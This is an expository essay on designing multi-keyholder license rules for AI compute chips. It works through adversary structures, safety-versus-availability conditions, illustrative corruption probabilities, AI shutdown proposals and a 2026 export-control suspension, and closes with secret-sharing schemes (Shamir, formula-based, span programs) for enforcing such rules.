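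However, neither of the two main rules is still suitable. The wide rule lets the state and the court authorize, which is no longer safe. The narrow rule doesn't let the lab and the ally authorize, so it is no longer available if the state and the court refuse. A suitable rule now has to authorize {L,A} as well as {A,C}, and must not authorize {S,C}. Only {L,C} and {S,A} remain optional, which leaves four suitable rules instead of sixteen.

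Each pair added to the corrupt list limits the designers' choices in this way, because that pair must be unauthorised and the other two holders must be authorised. If the designers next decide that the state might also corrupt the ally, they add {S,A}. The list then has eight entries, the maximum, and the only rule left is to authorise any coalition that includes at least two of the lab, the ally and the court. The state still holds a key, but its key never affects whether a coalition is authorised. In any four-holder system that has to be both safe and available, the same is true of a holder that might be corrupt together with any one of the others.

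Suppose the designers add {L,A} instead of {S,A}, perhaps because the lab has built its largest data centers in the ally's country and the two have come to depend on each other. The largest corrupt coalitions are then {L,S}, {S,C} and {L,A}. Because {S,C} and {L,A} together include every keyholder, no distribution of votes or vetoes can make the rule both safe and available. The lab and the ally must be able to authorize if the state and the court refuse, but letting them do so is unsafe because they might be corrupt. Suspecting either pair is reasonable, and the designers could have accommodated one suspicion without the other.

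Adding a fifth holder can restore Q2. Let B be a second ally that might be corrupt, but only on its own. The maximal corrupt coalitions are then {L,S}, {S,C}, {L,A} and {B}. Any two of the pairs leave out B, and B with any one pair makes only three of the five holders, so no two coalitions cover all five. A threshold of any three holders is then enough to authorize, because no corrupt coalition has three members and at least three holders remain if a corrupt coalition refuses.

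Whether B helps depends on which coalitions it might join. If B always follows the first ally, perhaps because both belong to the same bloc, {L,A} becomes {L,A,B}. That coalition and {S,C} together cover everyone, so adding the fifth key doesn't help. The same happens if B might be corrupt together with the state and the court. However, B could join the lab and the state without breaking Q2. "Any three of five" would then be unsafe, but a rule that names specific holders would still work, as long as it let the first ally and the court authorize as a pair.

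Designers can also divide an existing key. Hirt and Maurer built their protocols by player simulation, in which a group of participants jointly plays the part of one. Fitzi and colleagues explain that the simulated participant counts as honest as long as the group can withstand the coalition of its corrupt members. Suppose three judges replace the single court, and any two can sign for it. The state would then have to corrupt two judges to control the court's signature. If the designers believe that the state could corrupt one judge but never two, they can remove {S,C} from the list. The largest remaining coalitions, {L,S}, {L,A} and {C}, satisfy Q2 without a fifth holder.

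In lecture slides, Hirt gives a formula for the new list of corrupt coalitions. Applied to the judges, it includes a coalition if the members outside the court were on the old list and too few judges are corrupt to control the court. It also includes a coalition with any number of corrupt judges if the members outside the court were on the old list together with the court. The system can therefore withstand the lab, the state and one judge acting together.

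### Leaking, signing wrongly and refusing

So far we have assumed that a corrupt holder can do anything with its key, but real corruption is often more limited. A thief who copies the court's key can sign with it, but the court can still sign too. A ministry that has shut down cannot sign, but it hasn't given its key to anyone. Cryptographers treat these cases separately, which can make a list workable even if it fails Q2.

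*Trading Correctness for Privacy in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, 1998) considers an attacker who can corrupt participants in three ways at once. Passive corruption lets the attacker read everything a participant knows, active corruption gives full control, and fail-corruption only lets the attacker stop a participant. A 1999 follow-up by Fitzi and colleagues lists which participants can be passively or actively corrupted, instead of limiting how many. In its example with three participants, earlier protocols could withstand at most an attacker who reads any one participant's data. The new protocols can withstand an attacker who either reads the first participant's data or takes full control of the second or the third.

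Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues combined all three types of corruption in one list in *MPC vs. SFE* (2008). Each entry names the participants the attacker fully controls, those whose data the attacker can read, and those the attacker can stop. *MPC vs. SFE* also notes that some collusions may be more likely than others, and some participants more dishonest.

A license keyholder can misbehave by leaking its key, signing wrongly or refusing to sign. Each kind of misconduct can have its own adversary structure, but they affect safety and availability differently. An attacker can gather enough signatures for a bad license by using leaked keys alongside holders who sign wrongly, so safety depends on a list of all the keys an attacker might be able to use. Availability depends on a separate list of the holders who might refuse. A holder under an attacker's full control belongs on both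 lists because it can sign wrongly or refuse. A lab that would sign anything because it is eager to train may belong only on the first.

With one change, the Q2 proof then shows that a safe and available rule exists exactly when no pair of coalitions, one from each list, together includes every holder. If such a pair did, the attacker could use the keys of all the holders left after the refusal, and so could authorize whatever those holders must be able to authorize. If no pair does, the designers can authorize every coalition that is not on the first list.

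Earlier, the threats {S,C} and {L,A} together made a four-holder system impossible. Here, only the misconduct of these two extra pairs changes. The base case still allows full corruption of {L,S}, {A} and {C}.

| What {S,C} and {L,A} might do | Keys an attacker might use | Holders who might refuse | A rule that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | {L,S}, {S,C}, {L,A} | {L,S}, {S,C}, {L,A} | None |
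| Refuse, but not leak or sign wrongly | {L,S}, {A}, {C} | {L,S}, {S,C}, {L,A} | Wide |
| Leak, but still sign honestly | {L,S}, {S,C}, {L,A} | {L,S}, {A}, {C} | Narrow |

The second row might describe a constitutional crisis in which the state and the court stop functioning, or a trade dispute in which the lab and the ally withhold their signatures. The wide rule works because either pair can authorize when the other is missing. The third row might describe two holders who store their keys in the same faulty product, so that one burglar could copy both keys. The narrow rule works because neither pair's two keys are enough to authorize. Asking what a suspected coalition might do can therefore be more useful than adding another keyholder.

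For threshold rules the same reasoning gives a simple count. Suppose that up to *a* of *n* holders are fully corrupt, up to *p* others leak their keys, and up to *f* others refuse. The number of signatures required must be greater than *a + p* and no more than *n − a − f*. Such a number exists exactly when

2*a* + *p* + *f* < *n*.

If one of four holders is fully corrupt and another leaks, an "any three of four" rule works. If the second holder refuses instead of leaking, "any two of four" works.

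Multi-party computation has a stricter condition. Fitzi and colleagues found in 1998 that the condition is 2*a* + 2*p* + *f* < *n* when there is a broadcast channel and a negligible chance of error is allowed, so a leak counts twice and a refusal once. Their protocols hide each private number in a polynomial of degree *a + p*, and multiplying two hidden numbers doubles the degree. Checking who has signed a license doesn't involve this multiplication, so a leak counts only once.

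Refusals can also carry information, as Beerliová-Trubíniová and colleagues show with an example of four participants. The attacker can either read the first participant's data, or control the second or third and also stop the fourth. The fourth participant does the calculation first. If it crashes, the others know that the attacker isn't reading the first participant's data, so the first can safely take over. This works for a single calculation, but it isn't perfectly secure for one that has to carry secret values from one step to the next.

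The same trick does not work for licenses, because a keyholder's refusal may be honest, whereas a crash in these protocols is always a fault. In the base case, a corrupt refusal by the ally would prove that the other three are honest, but if the system relaxed its rule after each refusal, honest refusals would be useless.

### Accepting "off" as the outcome

All of this assumes that the chips must keep running when a corrupt coalition refuses to sign. If the designers are willing to let the chips stop, the rule doesn't have to tolerate any refusals, and Q2 is no longer needed. A safe rule then exists unless all the holders might be corrupt together. With four holders, for example, requiring all four signatures is safe even if any three collude.

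Multi-party computation offers the same trade-off. Availability there is called robustness, which means that an attacker cannot stop a computation once the participants have committed their data. *Hybrid-Secure MPC* (Lucas, Raub and Maurer, 2009) describes protocols that give up robustness to withstand the corruption of up to all but one participant, as long as the attacker has limited computing power. *Graceful Degradation in Multi-Party Computation* (Hirt, Lucas and colleagues, 2011) criticizes the usual all-or-nothing designs, in which one corrupt participant too many can destroy every guarantee. It presents protocols whose guarantees weaken as more participants become corrupt. A license system that turns off before it issues an improper license likewise loses availability before safety.

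Designers who accept "off" can authorize every coalition that isn't on the corrupt list, as in the Q2 proof. They don't have to require every signature, which would let any one holder stop the chips. For the impossible list of {L,S}, {S,C} and {L,A}, the authorized coalitions are {L,C}, {S,A}, {A,C} and every coalition of three or more. This rule is safe against all the listed coalitions, and it is available if the lab and the state both refuse or if any one holder does. Of the coalitions on the corrupt list, only {S,C} and {L,A}, the two that caused the contradiction, can turn the chips off by refusing. No safe rule can do better, because any further coalition it authorized would be on the corrupt list.

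The designers can also accept "off" for some refusals and not others. Suppose they want the chips to keep running when any one holder refuses, but would let them stop if the lab and the state both refused. The ally and the court then no longer need to be able to act without the other two, so the designers can add {A,C} to the list of coalitions that might sign wrongly, alongside {L,S}. The most permissive rule that meets these requirements is the two-sided rule, which requires one signature from the lab or the state and one from the ally or the court. It fails in the base case only because the chips must keep running there when the lab and the state refuse together.

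How acceptable it is for chips to be off depends on what they are used for. A developer loses time and money when a training run is delayed, but stopping the chips behind a hospital's AI system could hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest treating research chips differently from those that serve existing systems, which would let designers use a safety-only rule for the first group and insist on availability for the second. Even for research chips, the lab and the ally might get most of what they want under such a rule by refusing to renew proper licenses, without ever issuing an improper one.

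## Choosing the corrupt coalitions and testing the choice

The theorems start from a list of corrupt coalitions, which the designers have to supply. The base case lists the lab and the state together, the ally alone, and the court alone, based on a few plausible remarks about who might collude. To defend that list to a legislature, the designers would have to show who has power over each keyholder and how that power could make the keyholder sign or refuse.

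### Who has power over each holder

The obvious things to find out about a keyholder are who appoints its leaders, who funds it, who employs the people who handle the key, and who can legally compel it to act. The answers may support different conclusions about who controls it. An American president nominates federal judges but cannot dismiss them or cut their pay, so the power to appoint gives less control over a court than over an agency whose director the president can fire.

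Funding can influence a keyholder even when nobody gives an order. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Experts advising the governor suggested that state officials could assign the auditors' work instead of the labs doing so. If an auditor held a key, this change would make the auditor depend less on the lab and more on the government.

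Ownership is easier to check, and lawyers already have a test for it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Ted Lieu's shutdown bill in the US House of Representatives, adds the revenue of a company's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is an entity that controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Two affiliates should never hold separate keys as if they were independent. But the test would miss a lab's dependence on one government contract, or a judge's hope for promotion.

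Four holders form six pairs to examine. The links below are illustrative, and a real list would need contracts, statutes and budgets as evidence.

| Pair | What could link them | What would suggest independence |
|---|---|---|
| Lab and state | Contracts, emergency orders, export controls | The lab has refused the state and stayed in business |
| State and court | Appointments, budgets, threats to ignore rulings | The court rules against the state, and the state obeys |
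| Lab and ally | Data centers or subsidies in the ally's country | The lab could move its work elsewhere |
| State and ally | Defence guarantees, trade, shared intelligence | The ally has refused requests that mattered to the state |
| Lab and court | Judges' investments, the lab's technical advice | Judges disclose their interests and use their own experts |
| Ally and court | The same key-storage product, a common blackmailer | Separate suppliers and separate security staff |

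An adversary who controls one holder may also gain control of another through it. If the state can make the lab do what it wants, every corrupt coalition that contains the state should also contain the lab. When the designers in the earlier example added {S,C} because the head of state might control the court, they assumed that a state that controlled the court would not also control the lab. If it would, the coalition is {L,S,C}. Together with {A}, this covers all four holders, so Q2 fails and no rule is both safe and available.

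Two holders count as one party if each of the largest corrupt coalitions contains both of them or neither. The lab and the state meet this test in the base case, so it has four keys but only three independent parties. Three is also the minimum for a safe and available rule if every party might be corrupt on its own, because with only two, the two possible corrupt coalitions would together include everyone.

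### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive covering its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but disabled both models for every customer, keeping its other models available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the company did not try to separate its customers by nationality, and calls the directive the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

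As Anthropic understood it, the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. While the controls were in place, the company needed the government's permission to give any foreign national access. For those users, the rule was in effect "L and S", meaning that both the lab and the state had to agree.

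A lab's decision to stop can therefore depend on the state, but nothing in the episode shows that the state can make a lab start. The government did not order Anthropic to run a model or begin a training run, and withdrawing the controls only allowed what Anthropic already wanted to do. Ghaffary and Eastland also report that OpenAI held back at the government's request, first releasing GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners that the administration had approved.

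This difference affects the choice of rule, because designers can keep separate lists of groups that might sign wrongly and groups that might refuse. The June episode is evidence for putting {L,S} on the second list, whether or not anyone's motives were corrupt. With no other evidence, designers would put only single holders on the first list, and "any two of four" would pass both tests. The case for also putting {L,S} on the first list rests on other grounds, such as Forethought's argument that lab leaders and heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt a coup. The lack of a forced start is little reassurance, because a compelled signature works as well as a willing one, while an unwilling lab could carry out a training run slowly or badly.

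There is also some evidence that a lab and a state can be at odds. Anthropic is suing the Pentagon, which designated it a supply-chain risk in March after contract talks failed. An appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, while a federal judge in another suit paused it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). These rulings count against treating the courts and the executive as one holder, though two preliminary rulings cannot establish that the courts are independent.

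A multi-holder license would not have kept the models running, because a license permits chips to work but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. Even if the ally and the court had signed one, the state could still have given the lab the same order. Passing the availability test therefore doesn't guarantee that the chips will run.

### Who would hold the power to stop

American legislators have since proposed several ways to make emergency shutdowns a formal power. They differ in who would make the decision.

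| Proposal | Who would decide to stop | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Senate blocked fast-track passage on 16 September 2026 |
| California recommendations | California officials | Governor announced a draft bill on 23 November 2026 |

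Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order afterward. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

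Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul's objection stopped the attempt to fast-track the bill. Congress has met again since then, so the status of the federal bills may have changed by December.

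California's executive order of 18 September asked for recommendations by 16 November, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports. The order did not create a shutdown power. The recommendations would let state officials halt a model immediately, subject to later court review, and let the developer ask a court to suspend the shutdown order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They have no legal force until legislators act. Governor Gavin Newsom wants a bill passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, as Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators return on 7 December.

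All of these proposals except Kennedy's bill would give an executive branch something close to a veto. Courts would mostly act afterwards, and a foreign ally would have no role. None of the proposals would let anyone order a company to start a training run. California's proposal would add a second executive that does not answer to the president, so treating "the state" as a single holder may be too simple in a federal country.

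### A probability test

The list of corrupt coalitions only separates those that might occur from those the designers ignore. Probabilities allow finer distinctions. In this example, the numbers are illustrative, not measured. Each holder has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. There is also a 0.05 chance that a common cause, such as an emergency decree, corrupts the lab and the state together.

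Wrongful authorization means the corrupt holders can issue a license by themselves. Deadlock means they can block every license by refusing. The calculation treats the cases with and without the common cause separately, then weights their results by 0.05 and 0.95, respectively.

Without the common cause, the chance that all four holders are honest is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, and the chance that exactly one is corrupt is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.2916. That leaves 0.0523 for two or more. With the common cause, the lab and the state are both corrupt, and "any two of four" lets them authorize. The total chance of wrongful authorization is

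0.95 × 0.0523 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.09969, or about 10.0%.

The wide rule, which authorizes any pair except the lab with the state, removes one case. Without the common cause, the chance that exactly L and S are corrupt is 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.0081, which reduces 0.0523 to 0.0442. With the common cause, L and S still need a corrupt ally or court, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The total is

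0.95 × 0.0442 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.05149, or about 5.1%.

Deadlock under "any two of four" takes three corrupt holders. Without the common cause, the chance of three or more is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037. With it, one more corrupt holder is enough. Under the wide rule, the ally and the court can also block as a pair, which adds another 0.0081 when there is no common cause:

- any two of four: 0.95 × 0.0037 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.01302, or about 1.3%
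- wide rule: 0.95 × 0.0118 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.02071, or about 2.1%

The wide rule reduces the risk of wrongful authorization by 4.8 percentage points and increases the risk of deadlock by 0.8. Almost all of this advantage comes from the common cause. If the holders were all independent, the wide rule would reduce wrongful authorization and increase deadlock by the same 0.81 points, so the designers would gain only if they considered wrongful authorization worse than deadlock.

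The test can also show what happens if the designers suspect the wrong pair. In the last column below, the common cause corrupts the ally and the court instead. Each cell gives the chance of wrongful authorization, then the chance of deadlock.

| Rule | No common cause | Common cause corrupts L and S | Common cause corrupts A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of four | 5.2%, 0.4% | 10.0%, 1.3% | 10.0%, 1.3% |
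| Wide | 4.4%, 1.2% | 5.1%, 2.1% | 9.2%, 6.1% |
| Narrow | 1.2%, 4.4% | 2.1%, 5.1% | 6.1%, 9.2% |
| Two-sided | 3.6%, 2.0% | 4.4%, 6.9% | 4.4%, 6.9% |

If the designers are wrong about the pair, the wide rule is only slightly safer than the threshold and much more likely to deadlock. The two-sided rule does equally well whichever pair is corrupt, because it never lets either pair authorize alone. Designers who fear that a pair will conspire but can't tell which one may prefer the two-sided rule, if they can accept a deadlock risk of almost 7%.

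### Whether the list is too precise

Critics could object that a list of corrupt coalitions gives false precision. Nobody knows whether an ally's ministers would collude with a judge, yet the base case rules it out while requiring the system to withstand collusion between the lab and the state. Because the proofs are exact, a reader may forget that they depend on a guess. A named list is also politically difficult, because the designers have to say publicly that they suspect the government and a leading company.

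Choosing a threshold involves the same kind of guess, but the guess is unstated. Anyone who chooses "any two of four" assumes that no two holders are ever corrupt together. In the probability test, the wide rule has a 5.1% risk of wrongful authorization. Because that rule authorizes exactly the coalitions that are not on the base-case list, 5.1% is also the chance that the actual corrupt coalition is missing from the list. For the same reason, the assumption behind "any two of four" has a 10.0% chance of being wrong.

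The objection is still a good reason to distrust a single list. A sensible designer would try several lists and several sets of probabilities, and publish the reasons for each suspicion so that others can dispute them. The list would also need review after an election, a merger or a large new contract. A threshold is simpler, and rival holders can accept it without first agreeing on whom to suspect, but using one doesn't make the lab and the state any less likely to collude.

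### Bribery and coercion after the keys are issued

A list of corrupt coalitions drawn up before the keys are issued is made before anyone has much reason to corrupt the holders. A court with no power over compute attracts few bribes from people who want compute, but once it holds a key, its signature may be worth a great deal. Buying a signature is also easier than buying a vote in a secret ballot, because the briber can see from the license whether the holder signed.

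The rule itself tells an attacker where to apply pressure. Under the wide, narrow and two-sided rules, a corrupt lab and state need only one more signature, and either the ally or the court can supply it. They might offer the ally a trade deal or threaten a judge's family, and they can choose whichever target is weaker. The probability test left this out by assuming that the ally and the court are no more likely to be corrupt when the lab and the state are. Suppose pressure raises each one's chance from 0.1 to 0.3 in that case, another illustrative figure. The chance that at least one gives in is then 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 instead of 0.19. Wrongful authorization under the wide rule rises from 5.1% to

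0.95 × 0.0442 + 0.05 × 0.51 = 0.06749, or about 6.7%.

Standard cryptographic models allow an "adaptive" attacker, who chooses targets as events unfold, but the set of corrupted participants still has to stay within the adversary structure. Bribery can enlarge the coalition beyond anything in that structure. With four holders, adding the larger coalitions to the structure doesn't help, because {L,S,A} and {C} together include everyone and Q2 fails. If the designers accept that the chips may stop, they can require both the ally and the court to sign, which is safe even if the lab and the state buy one of them. But either the ally or the court could then block every license.

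B, the second ally in the earlier five-holder example, can restore availability if the lab and the state could corrupt any one of A, B and C, but never two. The only rule that is both safe and available is then "any two of A, B and C". The lab and the state could keep their keys, but their signatures would never affect the outcome. This protection lasts only while they cannot corrupt a second of these holders. Short licenses limit how long one improper authorization is useful, and being able to replace compromised holders makes it harder for an attacker to collect keys one at a time.

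## Secret sharing for rules that are not simple thresholds

Every license must be signed with a secret key. The designers can enforce the list of authorized coalitions by dividing that key so that only those coalitions can use it. Cryptographers call this secret sharing. A dealer who knows the secret gives each holder some data, called a share.

Kim, Kwon and Lee (2021), in *Linear Secret-Sharing Schemes for k-uniform access structures*, define such a scheme by two requirements. Every authorized coalition can recover the secret from its shares, and every other coalition learns nothing about the secret. A scheme that meets both requirements exactly is perfect. Let K be the secret and H(K) its entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outsider is about it. If H(K | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the shares of coalition X, the requirements are

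H(K | X) = 0 if X is authorized, and H(K | X) = H(K) if it is not.

The second requirement means that in a perfect scheme, an unauthorized coalition knows no more about the secret than someone with no shares, however much computing power it has. Cutting a 256-bit key in half between two holders would fail this requirement, because each holder would have only 128 bits left to guess.

### Shamir's scheme and the wide rule

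Adi Shamir's threshold scheme hides the secret in a polynomial. When any two holders may recover the secret, the polynomial is a straight line, because two points determine a line and one point does not. The dealer sets the line's height at x = 0 to the secret, chooses the slope at random, and tells each holder the height at a different value of x.

The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which would need dozens of digits for a real key. Modulo 11, for example, each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 11, so 14 becomes 3 and −6 becomes 5. If the secret is 5 and the random slope is 3, the line is f(x) = 5 + 3x, and its first three points are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 0 and f(3) = 3.

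Three holders with one point each have an ordinary "any two of three" rule. The wide rule has four holders and lets any pair authorize except the lab (L) and the state (S). The dealer can produce this rule by giving L and S the same point.

| Holder | Value of x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lab (L) | 1 | 8 |
| State (S) | 1 | 8 |
| Ally (A) | 2 | 0 |
| Court (C) | 3 | 3 |

To recover the secret, the ally and the court first find the slope. The height rises from 0 to 3 as x goes from 2 to 3, so the slope is 3. Going back two steps from the ally's point to x = 0 gives 0 − 2 × 3 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The lab and the ally get the same answer. Their heights go from 8 to 0, so the slope is −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and going back one step from the lab's point gives 8 − 3 = 5.

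The lab and the state hold copies of the same point, (1, 8). For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through that point and has the secret as its value at x = 0. A secret of 7, for example, would mean a slope of 1. The dealer was equally likely to choose any slope, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. The same reasoning applies to any single holder. A coalition can therefore recover the secret exactly when it has two different points, which is the wide rule. The base case already counted the lab and the state as one independent party, and here they hold the same share.

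If the lab and the state hold identical shares and someone uses the point at x = 1 to issue an improper license, no one can tell from the share which of the two it came from.

A small change produces the narrow rule, under which the ally and the court can authorize together, but the lab and the state together still need one of them. The dealer splits the 8 into two random numbers that add up to 8, such as 6 for the lab and 2 for the state, instead of giving each a copy. The lab and the state must now combine their numbers to get one point, and they still need a second point from the ally or the court. The lab and the ally together have one point and a random number, which is not enough. Each holder again stores one number.

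For higher thresholds the polynomial is a curve. If t holders must agree, the dealer chooses t − 1 random coefficients, and any t points determine the curve. With only t − 1 points, each possible secret still has exactly one curve that passes through it and those points.

Shamir's scheme can also handle weighted votes if the dealer gives each holder one point per vote. The narrow rule has six votes and a quota of four, so the dealer would use six points on a cubic curve, and the ally and the court would each store two. Splitting a point between the lab and the state enforces the same rule with four numbers instead of six.

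### One piece for each corrupt coalition

The dealer can also start from the list of coalitions that must not authorize, as in the general method of Ito, Saito and Nishizeki. In the simplest version, the dealer writes the secret as a sum of random pieces, one for each maximal unauthorized coalition, and gives each piece to everyone outside that coalition.

The largest corrupt coalitions in the base case are {L,S}, {A} and {C}, so the dealer needs three pieces. For example, the dealer could split the secret 5 into 4, 9 and 3, which add up to 5 modulo 11.

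| Piece | Who does not get it | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | L and S | A and C |
| 9 | A | L, S and C |
| 3 | C | L, S and A |

The lab and the state each have 9 and 3. Even together, they lack the first piece, which could be any number from 0 to 10, so the secret could also be any number in that range. The ally has 4 and 3 and the court has 4 and 9, so together those two have all three pieces.

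In general, a coalition that fits inside a listed coalition lacks that listed coalition's piece. A coalition that fits inside none of them has, for each listed coalition, a member who is outside it and holds its piece. Such a coalition therefore has every piece and can recover the secret, which gives the wide rule again. To produce the narrow rule, the dealer would make five pieces, one for each of that rule's five largest unauthorized coalitions.

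This method follows directly from the designers' suspicions, and an auditor can check it with no algebra beyond addition. But it needs more storage than Shamir's scheme, which gives each holder one number. Under the wide rule each holder stores two, and the difference grows quickly. If any six of ten holders may authorize, the largest unauthorized coalitions are the 252 groups of five. Each holder belongs to 126 of these groups and stores the pieces for the other 126.

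### Sharing a secret by following a formula

Benaloh and Leichter found a cheaper method for rules with a short formula. The dealer works from the outside of the formula inward:

- At an "and", the dealer splits the value into random parts that add up to it, one for each side.
- At an "or", the dealer passes the same value to each side.
- At a threshold such as "two of three", the dealer uses Shamir's scheme.

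The process ends at the individual letters. Each holder then has one number for every time its letter appears in the formula.

Suppose three officers act for the lab, and two of them must agree. Outside approval must come either from the court or from two of three allies. With O for officer, the formula is

(two of O₁, O₂, O₃) and (C or two of A₁, A₂, A₃).

To share the secret 5 modulo 11, the dealer proceeds as follows.

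1. The outermost operation is "and". The dealer picks a random number, say 9, for the officers' side, which leaves 5 − 9 = −4, or 7, for the other side.
2. The dealer shares the 9 among the officers with the line 9 + 4x. Their shares are 2, 6 and 10.
3. The other side is an "or". The court receives the 7 itself, and the dealer uses the same 7 for the allies.
4. The dealer shares the allies' 7 with the line 7 + 6x. Their shares are 2, 8 and 3.

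If the first and third officers cooperate, their shares rise from 2 to 10 in two steps, so the slope is 4 and the officers' value is 2 − 4 = −2, or 9 modulo 11. If the second and third allies cooperate, their slope is 3 − 8 = −5, or 6, and their value is 8 − 2 × 6 = −4, or 7. The two values add to 16, or 5. All three officers without outside help would have only the random 9, and the court with all three allies would have only the 7. Each of the seven holders stores one number. The method of Ito, Saito and Nishizeki would need six different pieces for this rule and would give two to each officer and ally and three to the court, so the holders would store 15 pieces in total.

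The dealer must use fresh random numbers for each split. Suppose the formula is "(L and S) or (A and C)" and the dealer uses 5 = 9 + 7 (modulo 11) for both pairs. The lab and the ally each receive 9, and the state and the court each receive 7. The lab and the court can then recover the secret, although the formula does not authorize them to. If the dealer uses 3 + 2 for the second pair instead, the lab and the court learn nothing about the secret from their 9 and 2.

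How much each keyholder has to store can depend on which formula is used to write the rule. The formula (A and C) or ((L or S) and (A or C)) for the wide rule gives the ally and the court two numbers each. The equivalent formula "two of (L or S), A, C" gives everyone one number, with L and S holding the same point as before. For the UN Security Council's rule, each permanent member would need seven points on a curve under the weights given earlier, but the formula "all five permanent members and any four of the ten elected members" gives every member one number.

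### Span programs

In 1993 Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson introduced monotone span programs, which cover all the schemes described so far. A span program assigns each holder one or more rows of numbers and fixes a target row. A coalition is authorized if its members can produce the target by multiplying their rows by constants and adding the results. Adding members only adds rows, so an authorized coalition stays authorized as it grows.

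Two different rows are enough to express the two-sided rule, (L or S) and (A or C).

| Holder | Row |
|---|---|
| L and S | (0, 1) |
| A and C | (1, −1) |
| Target | (1, 0) |

The lab or the state can reach the target with either the ally or the court by adding their rows, since (0, 1) + (1, −1) = (1, 0). The lab and the state together can produce only multiples of (0, 1), whose first entry is always 0. The ally and the court together can produce only multiples of (1, −1), whose second entry is 0 only when the first is too. Any coalition of three includes at least one member of each of these pairs, so it can reach the target.

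To turn the rows into shares, the dealer picks a random number r. For each row, the dealer multiplies the first entry by the secret k and the second by r, then adds the results. The lab and the state therefore receive r, and the ally and the court receive k − r. If k is 5 and r is 9, the shares modulo 11 are 9 and 7. An authorized coalition combines its shares the same way it would combine its rows to reach the target. Here it adds them and gets 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

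Koshiba gives a short proof that unauthorized coalitions learn nothing about the secret. If a coalition can't reach the target, the dealer could have started from any other secret, adjusted the random numbers to compensate, and given that coalition the same shares. For example, the ally and the court would also have received 7 if k had been 6 and r had been 10. Each combination was equally likely, so their shares give them no evidence for one secret over another.

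As shown earlier, no assignment of votes and a quota can express the two-sided rule, yet this scheme needs only one number per holder. Shamir's scheme is also a span program. For a threshold of two, the holder with the point at x has the row (1, x), so the wide rule uses (1, 1) for the lab and the state, (1, 2) for the ally and (1, 3) for the court.

Schemes of this kind are linear, meaning that the dealer computes every share by adding multiples of the secret and of random numbers. Smith notes that span programs are always at least as efficient as the formula method and can be far more efficient. *Resolving the Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* (Nir, 2026) states that if a rule has a linear scheme, its dual has one with the same total share size. The wide and narrow rules are consistent with this, since they are duals and need four numbers each.

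All these methods assume an honest dealer. Suppose the dealer of the wide rule's shares gives the court 4 instead of 3. The lab and the ally still recover 5, but the ally and the court now find a slope of 4 and recover −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Nobody notices until the ally and the court try to use the key, perhaps during a crisis in which the lab and the state have refused to sign.

Smith and Stiglic describe a protocol that catches such a dealer. The dealer shares many random numbers in the same way as the secret. For each one, a holder flips a coin to decide whether the dealer must publish all the values behind the random number or all those behind its sum with the secret. The holders check these values against their own shares. Either set of values alone reveals nothing about the secret, but a dealer whose shares are inconsistent can pass only by guessing the coin flips. With forty honest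 flips, the chance is less than one in a trillion. The protocol requires a reliable way to broadcast messages, and the corrupt coalitions must satisfy Q2.

The check does not stop a dealer from keeping a copy of the key. Any coalition that reassembles the key could keep a copy too, so a license system would do better to let holders sign with their shares without reassembling it.

### When a share must be larger than the secret

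If adding one holder's share lets a coalition recover a secret it could not recover before, that share must be at least as large as the secret. Before the holder joins, every secret is still possible given the coalition's shares. Adding the missing share determines the secret, so each possible secret must correspond to a different value of that share. With eleven possible secrets, the missing share must have at least eleven possible values.

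Cryptographers call a scheme ideal if every share is exactly as large as the secret. The wide, narrow and two-sided rules all have ideal schemes, but nobody has a complete test for which rules do. *Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes over Small Domains* (Beimel, Ben-Efraim and colleagues, 2026) describes finding one as a longstanding open problem. Earlier researchers had solved it for secrets and shares with two or three possible values, and the paper solves it for four and six using matroids, which are abstract descriptions of which sets of vectors are independent. If a rule has an ideal scheme with six possible values, it has one with any other number.

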